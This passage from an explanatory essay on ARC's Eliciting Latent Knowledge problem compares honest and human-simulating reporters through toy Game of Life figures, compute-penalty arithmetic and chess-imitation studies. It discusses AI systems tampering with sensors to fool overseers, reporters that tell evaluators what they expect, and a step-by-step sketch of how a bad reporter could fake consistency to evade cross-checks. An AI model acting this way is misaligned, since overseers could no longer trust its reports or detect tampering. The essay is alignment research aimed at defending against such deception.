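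The simulator can avoid this by assuming that labelers notice every photograph over the lens. Its answers will still match the labels, because the training set contains only cases that labelers answered correctly and with confidence, and in those cases they must have noticed any photograph. The simulator that the Alignment Research Center described for randomly hidden inputs uses the same trick.

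With this trick, the simulator doesn't have to guess what the labelers saw, but it needs a rule for finding photographs in z, which is translation again. The trick would also make the simulator more honest, since it would report photographs that real labelers would have missed. The simulator could still miss the memory attack, which the labelers have no concept for.

### A Game of Life with gauges

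A modified version of the Game of Life, used only as an illustration, allows a more exact comparison of the two reporters' work. Observers can no longer count live cells. Instead, each block contains a gauge, itself a pattern of cells, with a pointer that fills a box of n grid cells, the same size as the boxes for objects A to E. The pointer is up if an E has recently flown into the gauge and down otherwise. It has the same number of live cells in both positions, so the block's live-cell count doesn't reveal which way it points.

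If developers train the predictor to output the pointer positions, it must contain a rule for reading them. The simulator can call that rule, so the original comparison doesn't change. If the predictor still outputs block counts and only the labelers look at the gauges, the simulator has to store the pattern of a raised pointer, which takes n bits instead of the 2,000 it used for extraction before. The translator's description stays the same unless someone asks about pointers.

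The table keeps the other invented figures and adds gauges that display several different symbols. Each symbol takes n bits to store. The table also adds a narrow translator that takes 1,000 + n bits and answers questions only about Es.

| What labelers read | Bits for extraction | Simulator is shorter than the translator for all five objects | Simulator is shorter than the translator for Es only |
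|---|---|---|---|
| Block counts | 2,000 | Above 3,812 cells | Above about 19,071 cells |
| A pointer | n | Above about 4,265 cells | Never |
| Three symbols | 3n | Above about 8,533 cells | Never |
| Five symbols | 5n | Never | Never |

A single pointer hardly helps the translator that covers all five objects, but it makes the narrow translator shorter than the simulator at every size. Both have to store one large pattern, and the simulator also has to store everything the labelers believe. Christiano and colleagues' suggestion to train a reporter on one narrow question therefore looks better when the labelers' evidence is hard to extract.

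The effect on computation time is larger. The simulator compares n cells to read a pointer, as many steps as the translator takes to check for an E. It then takes another 1,000 × √n steps for inference, so it is slower than the translator at every size. With block counts, it became faster than the translator above a million cells. If labelers consult twenty gauges to answer one question, the simulator has to read all twenty.

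These results depend on the simulator having to match the whole pointer. If one cell is alive only when the pointer is up, the simulator can check that cell and ignore the rest. Extraction would then take little computation again, and the crossover points would return to roughly their original values. The translator can't easily use the same shortcut, because many things besides an E could bring a particular cell to life. This is the best case for ARC's remark about observations made for humans, because people build instruments to have a few states that are easy to tell apart. Whether those states are also easy to tell apart in a real predictor's latent state is an empirical question.

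### How much of the translation does the simulator need?

Requiring some translation doesn't make the simulator as costly as the translator. Divide the rules that connect the latent state to human concepts into those that both reporters need, those only the simulator needs for its evidence, and those only the translator needs for its answers:

simulator = labelers' model + inference procedure + shared rules + evidence rules

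translator = shared rules + answer rules

The shared rules add the same number of bits to both sides of the comparison, so the simulator is shorter only if the answer rules take more bits than the labelers' model, the inference procedure and the evidence rules combined.

This matters for ARC's example of a room that the predictor represents at ever finer levels. Suppose getting from atoms back to solid objects takes a million bits. A simulator that gets its evidence from the predictor's own footage avoids those bits, but one that has to find a visitor or a gauge needs most of them, and so does the translator. Adding another layer below the atoms would then add as many bits to that simulator as to the translator, so making the predictor bigger in this way would no longer favor the simulator.

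ARC can reasonably answer that the mismatch may not come in layers. Christiano and colleagues say they are most worried about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. Then a rule for finding gauges may not help much in finding diamonds. A general translator might need separate rules for thousands of concepts, while the simulator needs rules only for the few channels through which labelers learn about a case. ARC could add that these channels are fixed, because training a bigger predictor doesn't change human senses.

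That limits the number of evidence rules but not their length, since every rule has to refer to the predictor's nodes. If labelers use ten channels and people may ask about ten thousand concepts, the simulator probably still has much less to translate. But if people only ask whether the diamond is there, the simulator may have more to translate, since it has to translate ten channels instead of one concept.

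The evidence rules may also contain the answer. If the visitor picks up the stone and scratches a piece of glass with it, the simulator has to determine whether the stone is hard, whether it sparkles, and so on, to work out what the visitor will find. In the training cases, the shortest way to do this might be to check whether the stone is a diamond. A simulator that contains this check could answer from it directly, without using the labelers' model. It would then be a direct translator for that question.

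The two differ again when a fake is perfect. The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with imitations. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of cracking and make a yolk. In such a room, a simulator could translate all of the labelers' evidence perfectly and still report that the egg is real. But its rules would have to describe how things look and behave when tested, and these could be longer than rules for what the things are. As long as no such fakes appear in training, the shorter kind of rule has the advantage, and nobody has shown which kind is shorter.

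A simulator that contains some translation could be useful even if it answers dishonestly. If a bad reporter has to do something like direct translation internally, Christiano and colleagues hope developers could recover the translator with imitative generalization, a proposed method that searches for information people can use to do a task themselves. This would help only if the simulator translates the concepts people want to ask about. For example, people couldn't use rules for reading a gauge to work out where the diamond is.

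### Giving labelers more evidence on purpose

To exploit this, developers should choose instruments that respond directly to what they care about, and keep the readings out of the predictor's training. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* instead proposes withholding sensors only from the planner, which chooses the actions, and still training the predictor on them. The planner then has no incentive to fool those sensors, and a mismatch between predicted and actual-looking readings is evidence of tampering. But the predictor learns to output the extra readings, so a human simulator could extract them with almost no extra computation. The proposal also works best when the extra sensors take separate effort to fool, but a counterfeit diamond might fool all of them at once.

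Another idea is to train a model to predict any sensor's readings from a description of the sensor, so that labelers can consult sensors nobody has built. The Alignment Research Center points out that such a model trains only on sensors that exist. Given a description of one that doesn't, it might infer that something odd has happened to the dataset. And if the AI system would have found and tampered with the sensor, the tampered reading may be the correct prediction. The idea also works against making simulation computationally demanding, because it builds a decoder for every sensor anyone can describe.

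Labelers could also run experiments after the fact, such as building an X-ray machine to look into the vault. But if an AI system designs the experiment, the experiment might itself tamper with a normal vault and make it look suspicious. Exposing real tampering may not take fewer steps than faking it. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, an AI system spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering and could undo it in N. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10. An attempt of 3,100 steps takes 300 to undo, which is more than the 200 needed for a simple attempt from scratch, so the most thoroughly doctored vault would look the least suspicious.

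Christiano and colleagues' practical advice includes training some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that it is less certain what human evaluators can detect. They would combine these with many other reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. Under this scheme, evidence outside the predictor's output is useful if it makes answering honestly easier than simulating the evaluators for at least one reporter, even if others still simulate them.

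## How much computation does it take to reach the labelers' conclusion?

A human simulator that has the footage and the actions still has to work out what a labeler would conclude from them. It could copy the labelers' reasoning, including their oversights, or it could start from their concepts and beliefs and reason from them as far as its available computation allows, even to conclusions that no labeler would have had the patience to reach. A best-effort simulator takes the second approach, which keeps the labelers' concepts but avoids their lapses.

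There is a limit to how much computation it takes to copy a labeler's conclusion. If a labeler reaches a verdict after an hour of thought, the computation a brain does in an hour is enough to produce that verdict, however big a predictor developers build. Best-effort inference has no such limit, so the inference step can keep requiring more computation only if training pushes the simulator to reason better than a labeler does.

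### Labels from the person who operated the vault

ARC found such a push in the proposal to take labels from the vault's operator, who deliberately tries to fool the people watching.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that the camera is fine. If observers check three vulnerabilities at random, they will miss 97% of these attacks. A simulator that copies an observer will miss them too, and each miss will raise its loss. The direct translator gives the right answer whenever the predictor has modeled the attack.

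A best-effort simulator checks all hundred vulnerabilities, and it recognizes vulnerability 9 because the operator's plan uses only things that people understand. It therefore matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does.

Christiano and colleagues first describe a simulator that does perfect inference, then replace it with a best-effort one because perfect inference would take too much computation. The best-effort simulator will sometimes miss the operator's tampering. They argue that this happens only when the predictor has also missed it, in which case the translator is wrong too. If the predictor correctly forecast that everything would look normal on camera, it must have identified the vulnerability, so a reporter doing its best within the human model should identify it too. They admit that this argument skips some subtleties, including that the simulator may have to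 search about as hard as the predictor did, repeating that work.

Extra effort still wouldn't expose the memory attack, which involves concepts the labelers don't have. Christiano and colleagues point out that even an operator who carried out the attack would probably have found it by accident. A reporter that predicts what operators say would therefore be simulating someone as surprised as the observers.

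The ceiling on copying may not apply to the operator, even though the operator is a person with an ordinary brain. The operator reasoned forward from a plan to a list of actions, but the simulator has to reason backward from the actions to the plan, which can be far harder. In the extreme case that Christiano and colleagues mention, the operator makes up some text and encrypts it, and an equally clever observer would take exponentially long to recover it.

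Many problems are harder than running a hundred checks but easier than breaking a cipher. Suppose a plan exploits three of the hundred vulnerabilities, and the attack makes sense only to somebody who considers those three together. There are 161,700 combinations of three, which would take a person 19 days to consider at ten seconds each. If the plan can use any number of the vulnerabilities, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

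### What the hardness theorems prove

Gregory Cooper proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) that exact inference in Bayes nets, which includes reasoning backward from observations to their causes, is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every Bayes net would also quickly solve a huge family of scheduling, packing and logic problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

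The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a net. The net might contain fifty switches, each on or off with equal probability, and a lamp that lights only if the switches satisfy every rule in a list. A typical rule is "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 21 is on". The probability that the lamp lights is above zero exactly when some setting of the switches satisfies all the rules, so anyone who can compute that probability can solve the puzzle.

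Dan Roth showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996) that exact inference is also as hard as counting the solutions. If seven of the 2⁵⁰ settings satisfy the rules, the lamp's probability is 7/2⁵⁰, so anyone who computes it exactly also learns the number of solutions. Problems of this kind are called #P-complete, and computer scientists think they are even harder than finding a single solution.

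A simulator needs only approximate probabilities, but even those are hard to compute in general. In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993), Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed error below 50 percentage points when estimating how probable something is given certain observations. Always answering "50%" already guarantees an error of no more than 50 points. When there are no observations to account for, one can estimate the probability by sampling from the network and counting.

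These theorems describe how the work grows with the size of the net for methods that must work on every net, including nets built to be difficult. A particular labeler has one net of a fixed size. Exact inference in it takes some fixed maximum time, but the theorems don't determine whether that is a millisecond or longer than the age of the universe. The time depends heavily on the net's shape. If the links form a tree, with only one path between any two variables, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the size of the net. It can be much harder when variables influence each other along many interconnected paths.

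Labelers also answer questions in minutes, and nobody thinks they do it by solving NP-hard problems in general. They approximate or give up, so the theorems don't apply to a simulator that copies the labelers. For a best-effort simulator, the theorems rule out any single method that is fast on every case, but they leave open whether the cases that come up in training are slow. The theorems also apply to the predictor, since it too reasons from observations to causes, and a problem that is too hard for the simulator may be too hard for the predictor.

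### Penalizing computation time

The simulator has to run inference in the labelers' whole net even to answer one simple question. ARC considered using this difficulty to select the honest reporter, by penalizing or capping the reporter's running time.

A penalty on computation time at first seems to fail for the same reason as a penalty on description length. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor has 10¹³ nodes. Answering almost any question might mean looking at many of them, which takes a long time even if the work on each node is small. If the simulator's running time were constant, the simulator would be the faster reporter once the predictor was large enough.

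The running time of a best-effort simulator isn't constant, though. As developers get more computing power, the simulator can do more inference, and it may need to in order to keep up with a better predictor on the operator's labels. Christiano and colleagues think the translator might have a lasting advantage because it reuses inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator starts from scratch.

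Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor spends 1,000 steps on each of its 10¹³ nodes, or 10¹⁶ steps in all. The translator reads every node once, which takes 10¹³ steps. The simulator needs a tenth as much inference as the predictor to match the labels, so it takes 10¹⁵ steps, a hundred times as many as the translator. If the predictor becomes a thousand times larger and the other two grow in proportion, the translator is still a hundred times faster than the simulator.

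Reusing the predictor's work could also shorten the translator's description, but Christiano has argued that it can do so by at most the length of the labelers' model. That length was 15,000 bits in the Game of Life example and doesn't depend on the predictor. In contrast, reuse can save up to all the computation time the simulator would use for inference, which grows with the size of the computers. A penalty on time might therefore work for predictors so large that a penalty on length would select the simulator.

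The penalty also requires a reporter whose running time can vary. Many neural networks pass every input through the same layers, so slow and quick ways of answering would receive the same penalty. Christiano and colleagues note that their sample code works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it spends on a given input. In practice, they would calculate the time from the network's design instead of measuring it with a clock, so that gradient descent can reduce it.

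### Easy cases and impossible ones

ARC's counterexample is that the inference problems in the training set may all be easy enough for the simulator to solve exactly. The simulator's running time would then be constant again, and it would run faster than the translator once the predictor is large enough.

Christiano and colleagues don't believe that exact inference is feasible in general, because the world contains problems like encrypted messages. But if the simulator can't decrypt a message, the predictor probably can't either. If a label depends on what that message says, both reporters get it wrong, and the translator has no advantage. The translator gains an advantage only when the predictor has worked something out by a long computation that the simulator would have to repeat.

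To try to construct such a case, suppose the operator runs a million small motor movements, each of which labelers understand, that leave a hatch under the pedestal either open or shut. The operator has rehearsed the sequence in a copy of the building and knows how it ends. An open hatch lets in a little light, so the predictor had to follow all million movements to get the brightness of the footage right. The translator only has to look up whether the hatch is open, while the simulator has to go through the movements again. Developers can make the sequence as long as they like.

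Unfortunately, the simulator may not have to repeat them. It has the footage, so it could learn to judge the hatch from the brightness and ignore the movements. Other cases may have a similar weakness, because the predictor infers hidden facts to help forecast the footage. Those facts tend to leave some trace there, and a simulator that can read the trace gets the answer quickly. Christiano and colleagues therefore require that the training set contain hard enough inference problems, and that no other change to the simulator save more time than switching to translation.

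They regard this counterexample as much more hopeful than the earlier ones and don't rule out a clever dataset that satisfies both conditions, but they have no method for constructing one. If they had to train a reporter at short notice, they would ask highly skilled labelers to devise cases that require as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what really happened.

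### An hour of a labeler's thought

The computation needed to simulate the labelers may have a fixed upper limit, but that limit could still be very high. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Several of his methods gave figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

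If the simulator copies a labeler who thinks for an hour at 10¹⁵ operations per second, it needs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the translator reads all 10¹³ nodes of ARC's example predictor and spends one operation on each, it needs 10¹³ operations. The simulator therefore needs 360,000 times as many operations as the translator.

The comparison is sensitive to both assumptions. The table below shows how many operations it takes to copy a labeler. If the translator uses one operation per node, it becomes as slow as the simulator when it has that many nodes.

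| Labeler thinks for | Brain at 10¹³ per second | Brain at 10¹⁵ per second | Brain at 10¹⁷ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| A 40-hour week | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²² |

For a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, the translator is faster in every cell. In the top left cell it is only ten times faster, so it would be slower if it needed more than ten operations per node. With an hour of thought and the middle estimate, it could use up to 360,000 operations per node. A time penalty therefore seems to favor honesty over faithful copying for a predictor of this size, but ARC's argument still holds for predictors with more than 3.6 × 10¹⁸ nodes.

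The table gives the computation needed to simulate a whole brain, but nobody would expect training to produce such a literal copy. The computation actually needed could be far lower, because much of what a brain does in an hour has nothing to do with diamonds, and a trained network may recognize immediately what a labeler had to think through. Some measurements are available from chess.

### How much search it takes to predict a chess player

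A program that predicts which move a chess player will choose in a given position does something similar to the second half of a human simulator's job. It can skip the first half, extraction, because the board is in plain view. Millions of games record which moves people chose, and each player has a rating, often called Elo, that runs from roughly 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals. Researchers can also switch search on and off. Search is the traditional way chess programs reason, by trying out possible moves and replies before choosing.

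Making a strong chess program search less did not make it play much like a person when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They used games from the website Lichess to make nine test sets for players rated from 1100 to 1999, each with about 500,000 positions, and left out openings and moves made in a hurry. They then limited the program Stockfish to searching between 1 and 15 moves deep. These versions chose the human player's move only 33–41% of the time. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest searches were generally the best predictors even of weak players, whom they would have beaten easily.

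So cutting an engine's computation makes it weaker but doesn't make it play like a human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had more success predicting human moves with Maia, a set of neural networks they trained on 12 million human games per rating band. Maia predicts the next move from the position and recent moves, without search, with up to 52.9% accuracy. When the researchers added a small tree search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

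The loss of accuracy came from the search method, so it doesn't show that a simulator needs little computation. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took the same Maia networks and added a search with a penalty for straying from the network's guess about what a human would do. A parameter sets the size of the penalty. They tried several values, always with 50 playouts, which are short explorations of a line of play. They did the same for the board game Go with a network trained on professional games.

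| Players | Accuracy without search | Best accuracy with search | Accuracy with the loosest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search that stays close to human habits helps a little, and in chess it helps more for better players. At a rating of 1100, using about fifty times the computation raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If developers penalized computation time, training would be unlikely to favor the extra search for so small a gain.

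Jacob and colleagues also found that search improved each network's predictions most for players rated above those it had learned from. With some search added, a model of mediocre players resembles a model of better players. A best-effort simulator relies on the same effect when it starts from what ordinary observers believe and thinks for longer than they do.

Accuracy averaged over all moves can hide a large difference in ability. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million games to predict a player's move and how long the player would think about it. Their adaptive search explores more in positions where a person would take longer, averaging 50 playouts. On 884,049 test positions, search raised accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and an advantage appeared from about 2300 Elo upward.

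But when Allie played against people, search made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues collected 7,483 games with 2,412 players. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with adaptive search. When the same average amount of search was spread evenly over all positions, it performed at 2318. Most moves in a game are easy to guess, and a few that require calculation decide the result. A reporter could likewise agree with labelers on nearly every ordinary question with little inference, yet fail on the rare question that takes hard thought. Unless the training set contains many such questions, these failures will barely raise the average loss.

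Later networks have outperformed Allie without using search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which treats each square of the board as a separate input and lets the network adapt to how the pieces move. With 79 million parameters, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves in Allie's test set, while Allie predicted 55.9% with 355 million parameters and search. A version of Maia-3 with only 5 million parameters reached 55.4%. The comparison shows that a better network can improve accuracy by more than search did, but it doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Maia-3 also had different training games and a different design.

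Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, ran a cleaner test of search on the strongest players. His system takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely and adjusts their probabilities. He trained two versions on the same games of players rated above 2800, with the same random seeds, but gave one version Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves, which come from a search. He scored both by the probability they gave to the move the player chose. The version with search had a 2.3% lower loss than the version without it for players rated 2800–2900, 5.1% lower for 2900–3000, and 9.6% lower above 3000. With Leela, which searches differently, in place of Stockfish, the reductions were 2.5%, 5.1% and 6.6%. Without search, the extra training on strong players' games lowered the loss by only about half a percent.

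The results in Go are similar. Search made almost no difference for strong amateurs, but it reduced the loss by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. Most of the earlier games were played before professionals studied with superhuman programs, so the players can't simply have memorized the programs' moves. Carlson concludes that search checks a few candidate moves, which a network trained on human habits doesn't do on its own.

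Search helped most, by 41%, in chess positions where Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it. It made the predictions worse where players deviated. These results fit the case of operator-supplied labels fairly well, because ARC assumes that the labels are correct. The simulator therefore has to predict what people get right after careful thought, which is where calculation is most useful. But Stockfish calculates far better than any player, so we can't tell from the gains how much of its search was necessary.

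A network can also do more of its work in later layers without taking more time. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) set the same Maia-3 network to imitate players of different ratings and switched off parts of it one at a time to see which ones affected its choice of move. He focused on forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the parts that affected the choice increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network, while the number of operations stayed the same. The shift also appeared for quiet moves and blunders, and it was no larger for longer puzzles, so it may not reflect thinking further ahead.

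Eight layers are evidently enough to imitate most players most of the time. Training can also replace much calculation with recognition. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) recounts that some chess networks reach up to human master strength with almost no search.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fast games, in which players often decide within seconds. Jacob and colleagues found signs that search improves predictions more when players have longer to think, and Zhang and colleagues point out that slow games are scarce in the online records. A labeler who studies one case for an hour is more like a player in a slow game. Chess has no real counterpart to an operator who has hidden a plan among a hundred possibilities, because both players see the whole board and nothing has to be decrypted.

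## Does the cost keep growing when labelers have AI help or answers are cross-checked?

A labeler working alone has limited knowledge and time, so simulating one takes a limited amount of computation. But Christiano and colleagues also considered giving labelers AI assistants, which could help them learn new concepts, run experiments and test hypotheses. The ELK report calls this "doing science". Developers would train the assistants by methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a task into pieces small enough for people to check. Nobody knows whether these methods work well enough, but ARC assumes for the sake of argument that they do, and that the assistants are as honest and helpful as their abilities allow.

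Assistance adds to what the simulator has to know. If assistants teach people how repeated memory reads can corrupt the camera, the vault's operator can stage that memory attack and label it correctly. A simulator that reasons with people's old concepts will get that label wrong. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams laser distance measurements to a person who sees every point but can't interpret them. If an assistant taught labelers to interpret the points, a simulator of those labelers would have to interpret them too.

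ARC responds with a bigger simulator, which makes the best inferences it can from the best picture of the world that people and their assistants could reach within the compute budget. The budget is tight, because ARC wants a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the AI system without an honest reporter. Within that budget, an AI trained by gradient descent may learn things that people and their assistants can't discover through science. For example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a system that can explain why a protein folds the way it does might take far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If the vault's AI tampers with the camera using knowledge that nobody could explain within the budget, both the assisted labelers and the simulator will miss the tampering.

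### A labeler who improves with the budget

ARC argued that the simulator's description stays the same length as the predictor grows, because it depends only on the labelers' model. A commenter on ARC's report pointed out that if the labelers have learned everything their assistants can teach them within the budget, a bigger budget allows better assistants as well as a bigger predictor. The labelers then know more, so describing them takes more bits. The commenter also asked why ARC had acknowledged a similar effect for computation time but not for description length.

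Christiano agreed that something similar applies to both time and description length, and gave two reasons for focusing on time. He thought it plausible that developers could find a source of computational difficulty that keeps growing with their budget. He was less sure that description length has a similar source of growth, because there may be a fixed limit to the complexity of the best thing people can figure out by doing science.

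His other reason was that the assistants might share parameters with the predictor, or at least with one another, because training many separate parameters would generally add a lot to the training time. Without many separate parameters, the assistants may not contain much complexity that the predictor lacks. Developers can be much freer with computation, since a few high-quality labels are enough to rule out a bad reporter and each label can therefore use a lot of it. Christiano did not think these were differences in kind, and he did not hold the view strongly.

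If people's understanding has a limit, assistance only postpones the point at which the simulator becomes shorter than the translator. In the invented figures for the Game of Life, the labelers' model took 15,000 bits and the simulator became shorter at 3,812 cells per object. If assistants could expand the model to at most 10 million bits, the simulator would become shorter at about 2 million cells at the latest. Without a limit, the translator stays shorter only if the labelers' model grows at least as fast as the translation rules, and better assistants don't guarantee that.

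The assistants could make a much bigger difference to computation time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers need 10,000 careful labels and that the assistants use a million times as much computation on each label as the predictor uses on one forecast. All the labels together then take as much computation as 10 billion forecasts. If training the predictor took as much as a trillion forecasts, labeling adds 1% to that. But a simulator that had to repeat the assistants' work would need a million times as much computation to answer one question as the predictor needs for one forecast. ARC requires the finished system to run about as fast as it would without the reporter, so this simulator would be far too slow.

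The simulator may not have to repeat all that work, though, because much of what the assistants do for one label carries over to the next. For example, once they have worked out how memory reads corrupt a camera, a simulator can store that finding. Storing it makes the simulator's description longer, but applying it takes little time. Only the work that assistants have to do from scratch in each case keeps adding to the simulator's computation time, and even then the simulator might find a faster way to the same answer.

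### Knowledge that affects the labels

The Alignment Research Center conceded that heavily assisted people might be too hard to simulate, but it asked for more than an argument that the simulator would be complex. Developers would also need a way to make that complexity matter for predicting the training data. Better AI assistants don't automatically provide one. Even if the assistants can explain transistors in detail, the simulator can leave that information out and still match every label if no label depends on transistors. A penalty on description length would then remove it. As the assistants improve, developers therefore have to keep adding cases that people could not have labeled before.

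If the assistants could teach people everything relevant that the predictor knows, the simulator and the translator would give the same answers, so it wouldn't matter which one training produced.

In the contest proposals that relied on a series of better and better overseers, the reporter could learn to simulate an overseer who still makes mistakes. Developers could prevent this by tagging each label with the number of the overseer who gave it, so that the reporter has to reproduce the mistakes of every stage. This makes the simulator's job a little harder, since it has to model how people's errors change as they learn. But a translator that ignored the tags and always gave the true answer would fail to match the mistaken early labels. The Alignment Research Center expects the simplest solution to be a model of how the labels were produced, given the tag. Such a model would behave badly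 when given a tag for an overseer that the labeling process could never have produced.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes a similar approach with language models. It conditions the model on varying levels of oversight quality during training, then asks it in deployment for the answers an ideal evaluator would give. The hope is that the model already has some idea of what such an evaluator would conclude. But no label came from an ideal evaluator, so the Center's objection applies here too.

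### Checking answers against each other

So far, each label has tested a single answer. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing a reporter when its answers about different cases are inconsistent. For example, people might find two cases with nearly identical actions and footage, and see that the reporter mentions tampering only in the case where it is visible. They could also look for suspicious statistics across many cases, which ARC calls "strange correlations".

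In ARC's example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over a certain range of cases, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond only looks safe. Some of these cases have property X, which means the vault reads one memory location over and over. The predictor models how these reads attack the memory, so it gives tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. Labelers can notice X but don't know what it does, so they keep their estimate at 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 50% of the cases with X, while labelers would have expected 2%.

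The simulator takes its footage from the predictor, so it too finds that the diamond looks safe half the time. It then explains each of those cases as a labeler would. Either the vault stopped the robber or it tampered, and labelers consider these equally likely. They think it very unlikely that both happened, because one is enough to explain the footage. The two reporters' answers come out like this:

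| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |

Christiano and colleagues also give 0.5% for the simulator's "both". That appears to be the probability among cases where the diamond looks safe. These are only half of the cases with X, so the figure for all cases with X should be about 0.25%. Either number is far below 6.25%. Tampering and safety almost never occur together in the simulator's answers, while they are independent in the translator's.

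Developers can test for this without knowing what memory reads do. They run the predictor on many cases with X, ask the reporter about each, and compare how often the diamond looks safe with how often people expected it to. They penalize a negative correlation between tampering and safety in the reporter's answers if the diamond looks safe more often than expected, and a positive correlation if it looks safe less often. Even honest answers could show a negative correlation, because the vault might only have the resources to either tamper or keep the diamond safe, but the simulator's would be more negative. Noticing a property like X might take a lot of work.

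### How a reporter could fake consistency

A reporter that simulates people one case at a time would fail this check. ARC sketches a bad reporter that could pass:

1. It starts with the human simulator's probabilities for the case.
2. It looks for a property X of the case and two other facts, Y and Z, that simulation would make suspiciously correlated given X. Here Y is tampering and Z is the diamond's safety.
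3. It works out whether people expect too much or too little of what X leads to, which determines the direction of the correlation.
4. It shifts its answers about Y and Z to push the correlation the other way, without changing what it says about the footage.
5. It repeats this for enough sets of facts that the consistency penalty falls by more than its other losses rise.

In the diamond example, the reporter could claim tampering in 29.3% of the cases with X and a safe diamond in 29.3%, including 8.6% where it claims both. The diamond would still look safe in half of the cases, and the two events would be independent. But the reporter would be calling the diamond safe 29% of the time when the correct figure is 1%. It could also swap the translator's numbers, claiming that the diamond is safe 49% of the time and the camera doctored 1% of the time, as if the memory reads were a clever way of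 protecting the diamond. The check on correlations can't distinguish the swapped numbers from the correct ones.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story will always pass the checks. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, but people usually need other preferences, such as one for simple explanations, to choose among consistent stories. A false story might score better than the true one, because the bad reporter can add correlations in whichever direction the check rewards. ARC doesn't know whether this rules out the whole approach.

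The theorem of Friedl and colleagues is also a reason for pessimism. It applies to training strategies that depend only on the agent's behavior, which include cross-checking the reporter's answers. But the theorem doesn't account for computation, so cross-checks could still be useful if lying consistently took more computation than telling the truth.

Most of the computation in ARC's sketch depends only on the labelers' model, so it becomes negligible when the predictor is big enough. The exception is step 3, where the reporter has to learn whether people's predictions are too high or too low. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several inputs with property X. If people expect 2% and the predictor gives 50%, ten runs are plenty, but reliably telling 2% from 3% would take a few thousand. Each run takes as much computation as a forecast, so the bad reporter's computation time would grow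 with the size of the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues think a bad reporter could avoid this with an intermediate model, somewhat better than people but far smaller than the predictor. If the intermediate model disagrees with people about how often X leads to a safe-looking diamond, people are probably wrong. In ARC's example, the labelers' net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 1 trillion × N. If the reporter runs the intermediate model 1,000 times and each run takes 1,000 steps per node, it needs 2 million × N steps. A translator that reads each of the predictor's nodes once needs 1 trillion × N steps, or 500,000 times as many. But if the translator only had to read one node in a million, it would be faster than the bad reporter.

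The bad reporter might not even need to run a model for each question. People's mistakes about X are the same from one case to the next, so the reporter could learn the directions of these mistakes in training and store them, though this would make its description longer. Developers could make this harder by constantly testing new properties. To defeat the intermediate model too, they would need properties that people mispredict in a way that a model of size 2N doesn't reveal. They can use the full predictor to look for these, but a bad reporter could then use a model of size 4N, or 1,000N. The computation needed to cheat keeps growing with the predictor only if developers keep finding human errors that no much smaller model can detect.

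ARC does not consider its argument conclusive, and thinks it quite possible that under some consistency check, direct translation would take much less computation than simulating the labelers.

### Provers who cannot communicate

Complexity theory gives a reason to hope for such a check. It studies how a prover can convince a verifier, who has much less computing power, that a claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a certain map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighboring countries match. If the verifier asks a single prover for the colors of France and Spain, the prover can make up two different colors on the spot. If two provers are in separate rooms, the verifier can ask each about one country, and sometimes ask both about the same one. The provers can be sure of passing only if they have agreed in advance on a valid coloring of the whole map.

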